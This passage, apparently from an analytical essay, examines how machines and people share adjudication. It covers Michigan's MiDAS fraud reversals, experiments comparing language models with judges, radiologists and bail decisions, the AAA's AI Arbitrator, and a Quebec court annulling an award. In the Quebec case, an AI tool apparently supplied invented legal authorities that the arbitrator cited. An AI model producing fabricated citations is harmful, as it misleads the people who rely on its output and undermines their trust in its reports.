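| Computer only, first review, 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Computer only, completed review, August 2017 | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
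| Some staff involvement, partial count, May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Some staff involvement, completed review, August 2017 | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

*Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, from Michigan Building Trades, gives the count behind the 93%. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency provided the final percentages, and the rounded numbers of reversals are calculated from them. In total, the agency reversed 43,928 findings, or 70% of those it reviewed, according to SBAM, a Michigan small-business association. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

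The 44% figure is best compared with the 85%, because both cover the completed review. The 93% comes from an early batch that seems to have been worse than the rest. If the final total includes that batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the other computer-only findings.

The gap between 85% and 44% also doesn't measure how much people improved the results, because the computer program started the cases in the second group too, then referred them to an investigator. The gap may understate the staff's effect if the program referred the more doubtful cases, or overstate it if the program referred those with stronger evidence. To isolate the effect of a human check, including any automation bias, researchers have to give people comparable cases in an experiment.

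The findings that involved staff are troubling even without a comparison. In May 2017, about halfway through that part of the review, 72% of the reversals involved averaged quarterly wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An investigator could have found this error by asking the employer for weekly pay records, but one who checked only whether the claimant had reported the averaged figure would have repeated the machine's mistake and approved the result.

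These rates have other limits. The review left out cases that had gone to appeal, and the agency was judging its own earlier decisions. The review also examined only findings of fraud, so it could not show how many real frauds MiDAS had missed.

### What it takes to contest a machine's finding

A human ruling protects a party only if someone can inspect and contest the machine's finding. The judges who sentenced subpostmasters were independent and could have dismissed the charges, but they had no more access to Fujitsu's error logs than the defendants did.

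The party first needs notice that arrives in time and explains how the machine reached its result. A letter stating that "our records indicate unreported earnings" would have given the woman in the example little to answer. If the letter had explained that the agency divided her quarterly wages by 13, she could have replied with her last payslip. An agency can reasonably treat silence as acceptance only if it has good reason to believe that the person received such a letter.

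The operator must also keep logs of individual cases and of faults across cases. Keystroke records may show what happened in one branch, but a software fault is easiest to recognise as a pattern. An unexplained shortfall in a single branch looks like theft or carelessness unless the same discrepancy is known to have occurred in 40 branches, which makes it look like a bug. Both the subpostmaster on trial and the judge saw only one branch.

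Parties need to be able to obtain the logs. The Post Office ignored its legal duty of disclosure, so a stronger safeguard would not depend on the honesty of the party with something to hide. An independent body could hold the error logs, or the adjudicator could disregard a machine's finding whenever the machine's owner fails to produce them. The party that chose the system should pay to retrieve the data, since otherwise it can save money by making its records expensive to obtain.

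The burden of proof matters most when the logs are incomplete or nobody can interpret them. If the accused bears it, every gap in the evidence favours the machine's finding. Section 69 put the burden on the party relying on the computer. A less demanding rule would require that party to prove reliability only once the other side disputes the finding and gives some reason. Hamilton's 26 calls to the help desk would have been enough. They might also have been enough under the present presumption, if the court had heard a contested case and treated her complaints as evidence of a fault.

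All of this still depends on someone being willing to contest the findings. It took some 580 claimants, with about £18 million in claimed losses between them, to expose Horizon, and no party to a $4,000 dispute over a website could pay for an investigation on that scale. In Michigan, by contrast, the agency reopened cases that nobody had appealed. An institution that lets a machine find facts in small cases could do the same routinely by having people check a random sample of uncontested findings against the original records. A sample of a few hundred would have revealed an error rate close to Michigan's within weeks of the system's launch.

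## Experiments with AI judges and with people who rule on machine findings

Experiments that assign cases at random can measure the effect of a human check, which Michigan's review could not. Some researchers have given language models the cases that judges decided in earlier experiments. Others have shown judges or doctors a machine's output in some cases, withheld it in others, and compared the decisions. Each experiment covers only part of an adjudicator's work, and a short formula shows how errors in the parts combine.

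### The error rate of a pairing

Suppose a machine finds the facts and a person rules on them. Let *f* be the share of cases in which the machine gets a decisive fact wrong, *k* the share of those errors that the person catches and corrects, and *r* the share of cases in which the person misapplies the rule. After the person's check, the facts are still wrong in *f*(1 − *k*) of cases. If the errors are independent and each one spoils the result, then

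total error = 1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *k*))(1 − *r*).

Suppose a machine gets the facts wrong in 10% of cases and a person misapplies the rule in 4%. Together they get 13.6% of cases wrong if the person catches none of the machine's errors, 8.8% if the person catches half, and 4% if the person catches them all.

The choice between modes can depend on *k*. A person working without the machine might get the facts wrong in 6% of cases, for a total error rate of 9.8%. A person working with the machine does better than that only if they catch more than 40% of its errors. An AI-only scheme that used the same machine and never misapplied the rule would get 10% of cases wrong. The person working with the machine would have to catch more than 37.5% of its errors to do better than this scheme, because their own mistakes in ruling offset part of the gain.

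The formula leaves out the harm a real check can do. If the person overturns a share *j* of the machine's correct findings, the facts are wrong in *f*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *f*)*j* of cases. With *k* at 50%, a *j* of only 5% raises the total error from 8.8% to 13.1%, almost as high as with no check. Someone who rejects many of the machine's findings is therefore not necessarily a good checker.

### Models that follow the law more strictly than judges

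In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The case came from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had responded much as GPT-4o did, while the judges had responded to sympathy and much less to precedent.

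Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another version explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which describes these attempts, is a summary of their paper that the language model Claude drafted and they lightly edited.

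Models newer than GPT-4o have been at least as strict. For their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran reran an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). In that experiment, 61 federal judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a lawsuit over a car accident. For the exercise, some sat in Wyoming, which has a clear rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that weighs each state's connection with the dispute. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and which side the file made more sympathetic.

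The judges followed Wyoming's clear rule about 77% of the time. Under South Dakota's standard, fewer than half of their decisions matched the result the law indicated. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the indicated result in every version of the case, under either state's law, though some other models sometimes did not.

If a person who rules on machine findings departed from clear rules as often as those judges did, *r* would be 23%. The pairing in the example would then get about 27% of its cases wrong, even if the person caught half of the machine's factual errors. That figure is probably too high for a working court. The judges in the experiment had no clerk to research the question, and Klerman and Spamann link their result to the absence of appeals and public scrutiny. Still, an institution that keeps the ruling for a person should not assume that the ruling will be more reliable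 than the machine's fact-finding.

The evidence that judges respond to sympathy is weaker than the comparison with GPT-4o suggests. It comes from 31 judges and one unusual case. Klerman and Spamann studied almost twice as many judges and found no evidence that sympathy affected their rulings. Sympathy may count for more when the defendant is a person facing prison than when the question is which state's law applies to a car accident. In both experiments, judges followed the law less closely than the newer models did.

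### Whether strictness is a merit

In a lecture in April 2026, Posner treated the models' consistency as a possible weakness, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked the audience whether they would want law students as judges. His argument assumes that experienced judges are better at judging than students. If so, some of their departures from the rules may reflect skill, such as recognising when a precedent would produce an unjust result.

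The bakery's delay clause supports the opposite view. An adjudicator who cut the $400 deduction to $200 because the developer was likeable would be taking $200 from the owner, who had done nothing to deserve the loss. People who sign a contract with an exact term usually want the adjudicator to apply it, so for that clause a strict machine may serve them better than a flexible judge.

The clause on "professional quality", by contrast, is a standard, so two competent adjudicators can disagree about it without either making a mistake. *Silicon Formalism* follows Klerman and Spamann in counting any departure from the prescribed result as an error, but it acknowledges that a judge who departs under a standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. It leaves open whether the newer models' strictness makes them better or worse than judges. In the formula, *r* has a clear meaning only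 where the law gives one right answer.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* also found that the sentences GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, differed significantly less from one another than those of 123 retired judges did. That matters to a defendant whose sentence would otherwise depend on which judge was free that day. But low variation does not show that the sentences were right. If one judge in ten is too harsh, a tenth of defendants suffer and an appeal court can compare that judge with the others, whereas if every court uses a model that is too harsh, all defendants suffer and there is no milder sentence to compare with theirs.

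Posner suspects that the models are strict because of the text they were trained on. Judicial opinions give what he calls the "official story" of a decision, in which the rule leads to the result, and they reveal little about a judge's other motives. He also doubts that a model's stated reasons are what produced its decision. When a case could go either way, he prefers that a person decide it: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

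Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments tests fact-finding, because the file states what happened and nobody disputes details such as where the cars collided. GPT-5's perfect score is evidence of how well it applies a rule to given facts, which is the step that many proposals for hybrid adjudication would leave to a person.

### When the evidence conflicts

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, came closer to testing how models find facts. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases with both incriminating and exonerating evidence, and varied the order of the evidence. In some versions, the model also had to judge the defendant's guilt partway through the evidence. The cases came from an earlier experiment with people, so the researchers could compare the models' answers with people's.

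The order of the evidence clearly affected GPT-4o's judgments and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.2's, though it should make no difference when the evidence is the same. Having to give a judgment partway through also influenced GPT-4o's final answer, but in a different pattern from the one seen in people. Prompts that followed current advice on reducing bias did not reliably remove the effects in either model.

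A tribunal could easily check for order effects in its own cases. In the bakery dispute, it could have the machine read the file once with the owner's messages first and once with the developer's, and send the question to a person if the findings differ. People are also prone to order effects, but they are harder to test this way because they remember the first reading. The result on early judgments matters for systems that have to record a provisional finding after each batch of documents, because that finding may affect how the machine reads the next batch.

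The experiment measured consistency, so it cannot be used to estimate *f*. A model could give the same answer in both orders and be wrong each time. Estimating *f* requires cases in which researchers know what happened, including some in which a witness lied or a party altered a document. Michigan's reversal rates come from real cases, but MiDAS matched wage records by a fixed method, so its errors are weak evidence of how often a language model misreads a file.

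### A judge with a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at an arrested person's first hearing decides whether to release them on a signed promise to return or to require a cash deposit first. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a much simpler tool than a language model, uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation of release or cash bail.

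In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from a randomised trial of the PSA. A judge received the PSA's output in a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases and decided the others without it. The researchers calculated the PSA's recommendation in every case, so they could also see how often the judge's decision matched it when the judge had not received it. Kosuke Imai, one of the researchers, had led an earlier analysis of the same trial.

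| | Judge without the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge with the recommendation (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the PSA's | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge released | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended release, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge evidently gave it some weight, but still departed from it in almost a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient.

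Working out whether the decisions improved is harder. Researchers can see when a released person misses court, but not when a judge sets cash bail for someone who would have come back anyway, because they can't observe what that person would have done after an unconditional release. Random assignment helps because it makes the proportion of people who would have caused no trouble about equal in the two groups. If judges with the PSA release fewer such people, they must be wrongly requiring cash from more of them. The researchers can therefore estimate the difference in error rates between the groups without knowing the error rate of either.

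They found no significant difference, and the overall rate of wrong decisions was the same with the PSA as without it. Following the PSA's recommendations alone would probably have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who posed no risk. The judge may therefore have been right to depart from the recommendations so often. They also estimated that a large language model deciding alone would have done worse than the judge.

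The judge departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases, but this is not an estimate of *k*, because a departure catches an error only if the recommendation was wrong. The trial also concerns forecasts, such as whether someone will miss a hearing next month, which a judge cannot check in the file. A person ruling on the bakery's case can look up the time of the upload, so *k* should be higher in a documents-only case, provided that the person checks. The small effect of the PSA is consistent with other research on criminal courts. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

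### Radiologists with a machine's second opinion

A radiologist's question is closer to fact-finding, because the patient either has the disease or does not when the doctor reads the X-ray. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with a machine's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The predictions came from a 2019 image classifier, trained on about 250,000 X-rays, that gave a probability for each possible disease. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

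The machine was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although they moved their estimates towards the machine's. The predictions improved accuracy when the machine was very confident and reduced it when the machine was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own view and made confident ones less accurate. The clinical history, which the machine did not have, did improve the diagnoses.

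The researchers define automation bias as giving the machine's information too much weight relative to one's own, and automation neglect as giving it too little. The model that best fitted their data showed neglect. With neglect alone, the radiologists would have wasted part of the machine's help, but their average diagnosis would still have improved. The harm arose because they also mistakenly treated the machine's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

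The bakery's case shows how this mistake works. Suppose the adjudicator starts with even odds that the developer caused the fault in the order form. She reads the messages and the log and puts the chance at 70%. A machine given the same documents also produces an estimate of 70%. If the two estimates were independent, multiplying their odds of 7 to 3 would give 49 to 9, or about 84%. But if the machine's estimate rests on the same inference from the same dates, it adds no new information, and she should stay at 70%. If the log is misleading, it has probably skewed both estimates. Agreement between a person and a machine is therefore weak support for a finding when both relied on the same document.

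The experiment is evidence against the assumption that experts simply defer to a machine. But the radiologists always had the X-ray and could form their own view of it, while the judges in the Post Office cases could not do the same with Horizon's figures. So *k* depends on what the person receives as well as on how they think.

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out how a hospital should assign cases, given the machine's prediction, the accuracy of each arrangement and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the machine alone. Few cases suited a radiologist who could see the machine's prediction, although many more would have if radiologists had correctly combined the prediction with their own information. This supports assigning each case to one or the other, at least until training improves how radiologists use the predictions.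 A court would also have to consider that a party may have a right to a human decision even when the machine is more accurate.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

The disappointing results of both trials fit a wider pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. They measured differences using Hedges' *g*, where 1 is a gap of one standard deviation between two groups. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 lower than the better of the two working alone. Combinations did better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, and worse when it was the AI.

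The same team repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by an average of 0.35. The two averages are compatible. If a person gets 70% of cases right, a machine 85% and the two together 80%, the combination does better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone.

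Whether an institution benefits from pairing people with a machine therefore depends on what it would otherwise do. An agency where people now decide everything might gain from giving them a machine's findings, but one that could let the machine decide alone might lose accuracy by adding a person. It would need another reason to add one, such as having someone answerable for the result.

In the newer data, combinations of a person and an AI did better on both comparisons when the two handled different subtasks. This pattern favours dividing adjudication into parts, since it is closer to a scheme in which a machine finds the facts and a person rules than to one in which the machine drafts everything and the person reviews it. But Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the analysis was exploratory and does not show that the division caused the improvement. Researchers may have divided the work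 mainly in tasks that split easily, and mixed questions such as professional quality do not.

The results also varied widely. In both comparisons, more than 90% of the variation reflected real differences among the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor prediction for any one tribunal. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for *AutoAnalysis*. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had an agent from a different model family check others. They describe their own checks as small. The paper is therefore a case of machine fact-finding with a light human check, which is a reason for some caution about its numbers, although they agree with those of the 2024 analysis.

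### Judges with a chatbot

The largest experiment with working judges took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. In the first, 1,197 judges received the assistant and training in how to use it. In the second, 180 received the assistant but only a general course on technology and law, and in the third, 182 took the general course without the assistant.

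When a judge typed a question, JudgeGPT searched about 129,000 court opinions and statutes, passed the ten best-matching passages to the model, and cited them in footnotes that the judge could open. Judges used it mainly for legal research and writing help. The training taught judges to check JudgeGPT's answers against the sources. Judges who had this training used the tool about four times as much as those who took the general course. They also used it more for summaries and for improving text, and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

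Districts with more trained JudgeGPT users resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases per district per year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly. The researchers also had a GPT model compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the experiment, and it rated the later ones slightly better. Two Pakistani lawyers who compared some of the same pairs agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

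This is good evidence that a language model can speed up a court without an obvious loss of quality, but weak evidence that judges catch the model's mistakes. Small, plausible errors may never lead to an appeal, and a better-written opinion can still rest on a wrong date. The judges also heard the witnesses and recorded the evidence themselves, so a judge who used JudgeGPT to polish a draft had already done the fact-finding that a machine would do in a divided scheme.

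### Measuring the share of errors caught

Of these experiments, the radiology study is the most relevant to *k*, because its participants had the evidence, received a machine's view of a present fact and were free to reject it. But it measured how far they moved towards a probability, whereas a tribunal would want to know how often a person notices that a stated finding is false. The Dane County trial shows that a judge will sometimes depart from a machine's advice, and the work on JudgeGPT shows that training changes what judges use a machine for. Posner and Saran's experiments concern the ruling, so they are relevant to *r*.

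An institution could measure *k* before it adopted a divided scheme. It would take closed cases whose facts are well established, have a machine write findings for them, and plant a false finding in some. Adjudicators would then rule on the cases with access to the full record. The share of planted errors they corrected would estimate *k*, and the share of true findings they overturned would estimate *j*. With 200 planted errors and a true *k* of 50%, the estimate would usually fall between 43% and 57%.

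The planted errors would have to resemble the ones the machine actually makes. Glaring mistakes, such as the 186-day delay in the bakery's case, would make the adjudicators look better at catching errors than they are. The one-day time-zone mistake would be a fairer test. The institution would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the machine, because the errors that a more accurate model still makes may be mainly the ones that are hard to see. If *f* fell from 10% to 5% while *k* fell from 50% to 20%, wrong facts would still reach the ruling in 4% of cases, compared with 5% before.

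## The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

Two parties to a construction dispute can now have an AI system analyse their documents and draft the decision, which a human arbitrator then revises and signs. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body that administers private arbitrations, launched the service with its international division, the ICDR, on 3 November 2025. They call it the AI Arbitrator, although a person issues every award, the binding decision that ends an arbitration. The service comes closest to the mode in which AI drafts the whole decision and a person signs it, but the parties and the arbitrator have several chances to correct the AI before it drafts anything.

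The service takes only cases with two parties and no live witnesses, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that excluding live witnesses rules out cases that depend on whether a witness is believable. Questions of honesty can still arise, because whoever wrote a letter or a site diary may have lied.

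### From upload to award

Suppose the bakery owner hires a builder to replace her floor. He bills her $5,000 for extra drainage, and she says she never approved it. The contract requires her written approval for any extra work. The builder relies on a text message in which she wrote, "Looks right, but I need to ask my landlord."

Both parties must agree to use the AI Arbitrator, or the case goes to a traditional AAA arbitration. Each party then uploads a position statement, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises the claims, the exhibits and the law, and the parties confirm or edit these summaries. It then produces an account of the whole case, with each side's position, the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on this account, and the arbitrator receives their comments.

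The arbitrator then reviews and edits the AI's summaries of the key issues. In the dispute over the floor, one issue would be whether the text message counts as written approval. The AI writes an analysis of each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback before it drafts an award. The arbitrator revises the draft where necessary and issues the final version. The parties see neither the analyses nor the draft, according to the American Arbitration Association's web page for the service, *AI Arbitrator*. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules*, they can agree to pause the case at any time before they receive the award.

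### Where the AI finds the facts

| Stage | What the AI produces | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | Summaries of the claims, exhibits and law | The parties, by editing |
| Describing the dispute | A case summary, each side's position, the key issues and a timeline | The arbitrator, with comments from the parties |
| Framing the issues | A summary of each key issue | The arbitrator, by editing |
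| Weighing the evidence and applying the law | An analysis of each key issue | The arbitrator, by giving the AI feedback |
| Writing the decision | A draft award | The arbitrator, by revising it |

Once the arbitrator has issued the award, only a court can intervene, and only on narrow grounds.

The parties' check works best against misreadings. If the AI's summary of the text message left out "but I need to ask my landlord", the owner would probably notice, because the omission hurts her. An error that favours one side usually harms the other, so one of the parties usually has a reason to look for it. The subpostmasters and the Michigan claimants had just as strong a reason to check the machine's work, but they saw only the result. The step has another advantage, according to Mayer Brown. Parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator did not understand their evidence or arguments, and here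 they can check the AI's understanding before anyone decides.

The builder claims in his statement that the owner approved the work, and a summary that reports this claim is accurate even if she did not. The AI first decides what the text message meant when it analyzes the issue. It might infer that the owner agreed from the fact that the builder began the drainage the next day and nobody stopped him. She would first learn of that inference when she read the award. She may have a good answer, such as that she was away that week, but she would have had to think of mentioning it earlier.

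Party validation therefore protects the first steps of fact-finding much better than the later ones. Suppose the AI would get a decisive fact wrong in 10% of cases, half of them through misreading a document and half through a bad inference. If the parties catch 80% of the misreadings, 6% of cases reach the arbitrator with a wrong fact. If the arbitrator then catches half of the remaining errors, 3% of cases still have a wrong fact, compared with 5% without the parties' help. Even if the parties caught every misreading, the final figure would fall only to 2.5%, because they never see the inferences.

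The arbitrator's chance to comment on the analyses matters for the same reason. If the arbitrator tells the AI at that stage that the text message was not an approval, everything in the draft that follows from that inference changes. An arbitrator who waits for the draft has to find the inference inside a longer text written to support it. But early review may also make arbitrators reluctant to reject an award that follows from an analysis they have already accepted.

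### Training, savings and use

According to Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*, the AAA trained the system on what it says were more than 1,500 of its own construction awards. It then refined the output with expert-labelled examples. Past awards are useful for learning how arbitrators reason about delay, defects and unpaid bills, but less useful for learning to find facts, because an award records the facts as the arbitrator found them and seldom shows what the arbitrator overlooked. The experts' examples may fill that gap if they include the original exhibits.

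The AAA estimates that the service reduces costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25%, but its web page does not explain how it measured these savings. The estimates appear to predate the service's use in real disputes. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which dates from three weeks before the launch, attributes the same time saving and a cost saving of at least 35% to "early testing".

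Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the AAA also claims a case can take 30–45 days instead of the previous 60–75. That is a reduction of 40–50%, about twice the percentage on the web page. The two claims may cover different kinds of case or different parts of the process. Until the AAA publishes the comparison behind them, they suggest that the service is faster, but by how much is uncertain.

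The web page doesn't say how many cases there have been or how often arbitrators have changed the AI's draft. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026) mentions a first official case but gives no details, and Trend Hunter is a consumer-trends site that used AI to help write the article. So it is unclear whether the AI Arbitrator has decided a handful of disputes or hundreds.

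When the AAA launched the AI arbitrator, it planned to extend it to other industries, other types of case and higher-value claims, and later to multi-party or cross-border disputes. In June 2026 its web page still described only two-party, documents-only construction cases. The rules would allow a wider range of cases, because they apply to every two-party dispute on the AAA's online platform and their statement of scope does not mention construction.

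The AAA also uses the same system in its Resolution Simulator, which gives a legal team an analysis of how a neutral arbitrator might view its case before the team files it. The analysis is non-binding, so an error does less harm than it would in an award. But the simulator could affect who opts in to the AI Arbitrator. A builder whose case did well in the simulator has a reason to propose the AI Arbitrator, and the owner might reasonably ask whether the builder has already tested his arguments on the system.

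### Which cases qualify

The AAA accepts so few kinds of cases that it does not yet need an elaborate routing rule, but its entry conditions already depend on the value at stake, something close to novelty, and the parties' request.

The service is for low-value cases, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, and the AAA's launch announcement leaves higher-value claims for later without naming a sum. A mistaken award can do only limited harm in a low-value case, but people will also spend less time and money looking for the mistake, so the owner with $5,000 at stake may skim the summaries she is supposed to check.

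The AAA also excludes cases with complex factual or legal issues for now, answering "Not yet" to the question whether the system suits "complex or subjective cases". Complexity is only a rough guide to novelty, though. A dispute over 400 invoices may be complex but raise nothing new. A dispute over one text message may look simple enough to qualify even though it depends on a question that no earlier award has settled, which is where a system that learned from past awards has least to guide it. The arbitrator would then have to recognise the new question during the review.

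Because both sides must agree to the AI Arbitrator, each has a veto. In baseball, one player can send a call to the machine without the other team's consent. The veto protects a party who distrusts the AI, but it also helps a party who gains from delay. If the bakery owner wants to delay paying the builder, she can insist on the slower procedure. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects the system to reach consumer and employment disputes eventually. Consent could mean less there, because consumers and employees often accept arbitration as one clause in a standard contract, and a company could add agreement to AI to the same clause.

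### Whether a signature can hide delegation

People who choose an arbitrator expect that person to decide their case. Lawyers call it improper delegation when the arbitrator lets someone else decide it without their permission. The AI Arbitrator frames the issues, weighs the evidence, applies the law and proposes a result before the human arbitrator starts writing the award. The arbitrator could then adopt the AI's view without forming one, and the signature on the award would not reveal this. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how much reliance on AI is too much, and how anyone could detect it without an obvious sign such as an invented court case.

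The AAA's own descriptions partly support the objection. The AAA calls the AI an analytical tool, but also says it uses "legal reasoning" to draft a recommended award. Mayer Brown quotes Ms Gitman, a speaker on the service, as saying that "the system is designed to replicate a human judgment". If it does so and the arbitrator changes nothing, the AI has in practice decided the case.

The AAA replies that the human arbitrator is responsible for finding and correcting any deficiency before issuing the award. It says that "every award remains the human arbitrator's award, not the AI's". Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* reports that arbitrators are specially trained to review the AI's analyses and may reject an analysis altogether. The AAA's guidance on AI also requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgment and to verify a tool's output against trusted sources.

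These answers establish what arbitrators should do, but the experiments with judges and radiologists give reason to check whether they do it. The AAA is in the best position to check because its platform handles both the draft and the final award, which a party cannot compare. It could publish how often arbitrators change a finding of fact, a legal conclusion or the sum awarded. A low figure could mean either that the drafts were good or that arbitrators missed errors, so a test with planted errors would be more informative. Giving the parties the draft along with the award would let them judge the arbitrator's review, but it would also encourage the losing party to contest every change.

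The AAA's best defence is that both sides know the AI will do this work and have agreed to it. A Canadian court has since explained why the agreed procedure matters so much.

### The Quebec award with invented authorities

In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set aside an award because the arbitrator had delegated his authority to an AI tool. The case did not involve the AAA's service. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the ruling the first publicly reported decision to annul an award over AI-generated reasoning.

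The facts appear in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Centre de Santé Osman, a company that houses adults who need care, had contracts with a public health authority in Montreal, now part of Santé Québec. It claimed about C$1,225,000 for August 2019 to July 2022, when it had declared beds available but received no payment. The contracts required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021, and Osman's trade association sent the notice on 1 August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and the following month dismissed the claim because it was late.

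Osman and its association first argued that the 90-day clause was invalid, because Quebec law does not let contracts change the limitation period, which is three years for such a claim. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. A Quebec court may not review the merits of an award, so the challenge would have failed even if the arbitrator had made a legal error. In any case, Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract clause that required notice of a claim within 120 days.

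They also argued that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. He had supported his reasoning with one article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article. The references for the court decisions led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service, SOQUIJ, confirmed that the arbitral award did not exist. The arbitrator had cited no other authorities, apart from any in his summary of the parties' arguments.

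Santé Québec objected that Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure does not list the use of AI among the grounds for setting aside an award, and that nobody had produced expert evidence that AI had been used. Sheehan agreed that the code does not mention AI, but it does list failure to follow the applicable procedure. He also needed to find only that delegation was more likely than not. He inferred from the invented authorities that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and had failed to review the tool's output.

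The test has two steps. A court first asks whether there was a significant violation of the agreed procedure that casts doubt on the integrity of the arbitration. A minor irregularity that could not have affected the outcome is not enough. If the violation was significant, the court then weighs its nature and how far it undermined the proceedings and affected the award.

Sheehan gave several reasons why delegation violates the procedure. The parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten, so they were entitled to his decision. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations confidential, and a file given to an AI tool may not stay confidential. His most interesting reason is that an arbitrator who tries to justify a first impression in writing may discover that it is wrong, and one who has a machine write the justification loses that chance. Research assistants, clerks and translators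 may still help, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasons. Because the invented authorities were central to the award, Sheehan concluded that the violation had probably affected the outcome significantly. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

The invented citations do not necessarily mean that the arbitrator delegated his judgment. He might have made up his own mind and asked a chatbot only for authorities to support him. Sheehan's point about writing partly answers this objection, because searching for real authorities might have changed the arbitrator's mind. But the search might also have confirmed his view, since Sheehan himself cited an appeal decision that upheld a similar clause. A new arbitrator could dismiss the claim again with proper reasons, or uphold it, as another arbitrator had reportedly done on the same issue.

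Sheehan accepted that the result could differ if an arbitrator had used AI minimally or on a less important issue. The judgment is a trial court's decision, so it does not bind Quebec's Court of Appeal or courts elsewhere. It also concerned law rather than facts, since the relevant dates came from letters and emails and the dispute was about whether the deadline was valid. It therefore leaves undecided whether an arbitrator may adopt a machine's view of what happened.

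If a court applied this test to the AI Arbitrator, the losing party could hardly complain that an AI had drafted the award, because both parties had agreed to that. But they had also agreed to a review by a trained arbitrator, so an arbitrator who signed an unread draft would violate the agreed procedure as clearly as Jeanniot did. The parties' consent therefore protects the AI's work from challenge only if the arbitrator reviews it. A missing review would be hard to prove, since a draft that cites only real exhibits and real cases would show no sign of it.

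### LaPaglia v. Valve

In the United States, John LaPaglia tried to have an award set aside on similar grounds, but the court dismissed his petition without considering those grounds. LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, Valve's online platform. He claimed that Valve had broken competition law and that higher prices had cost him $3,266.72. Steam's standard contract required arbitration for such claims, and an AAA arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his together with those of 22 other customers. On 7 January 2025 Saydah ruled for Valve. The AI Arbitrator did not yet exist, so if he used AI, he did so on his own initiative.

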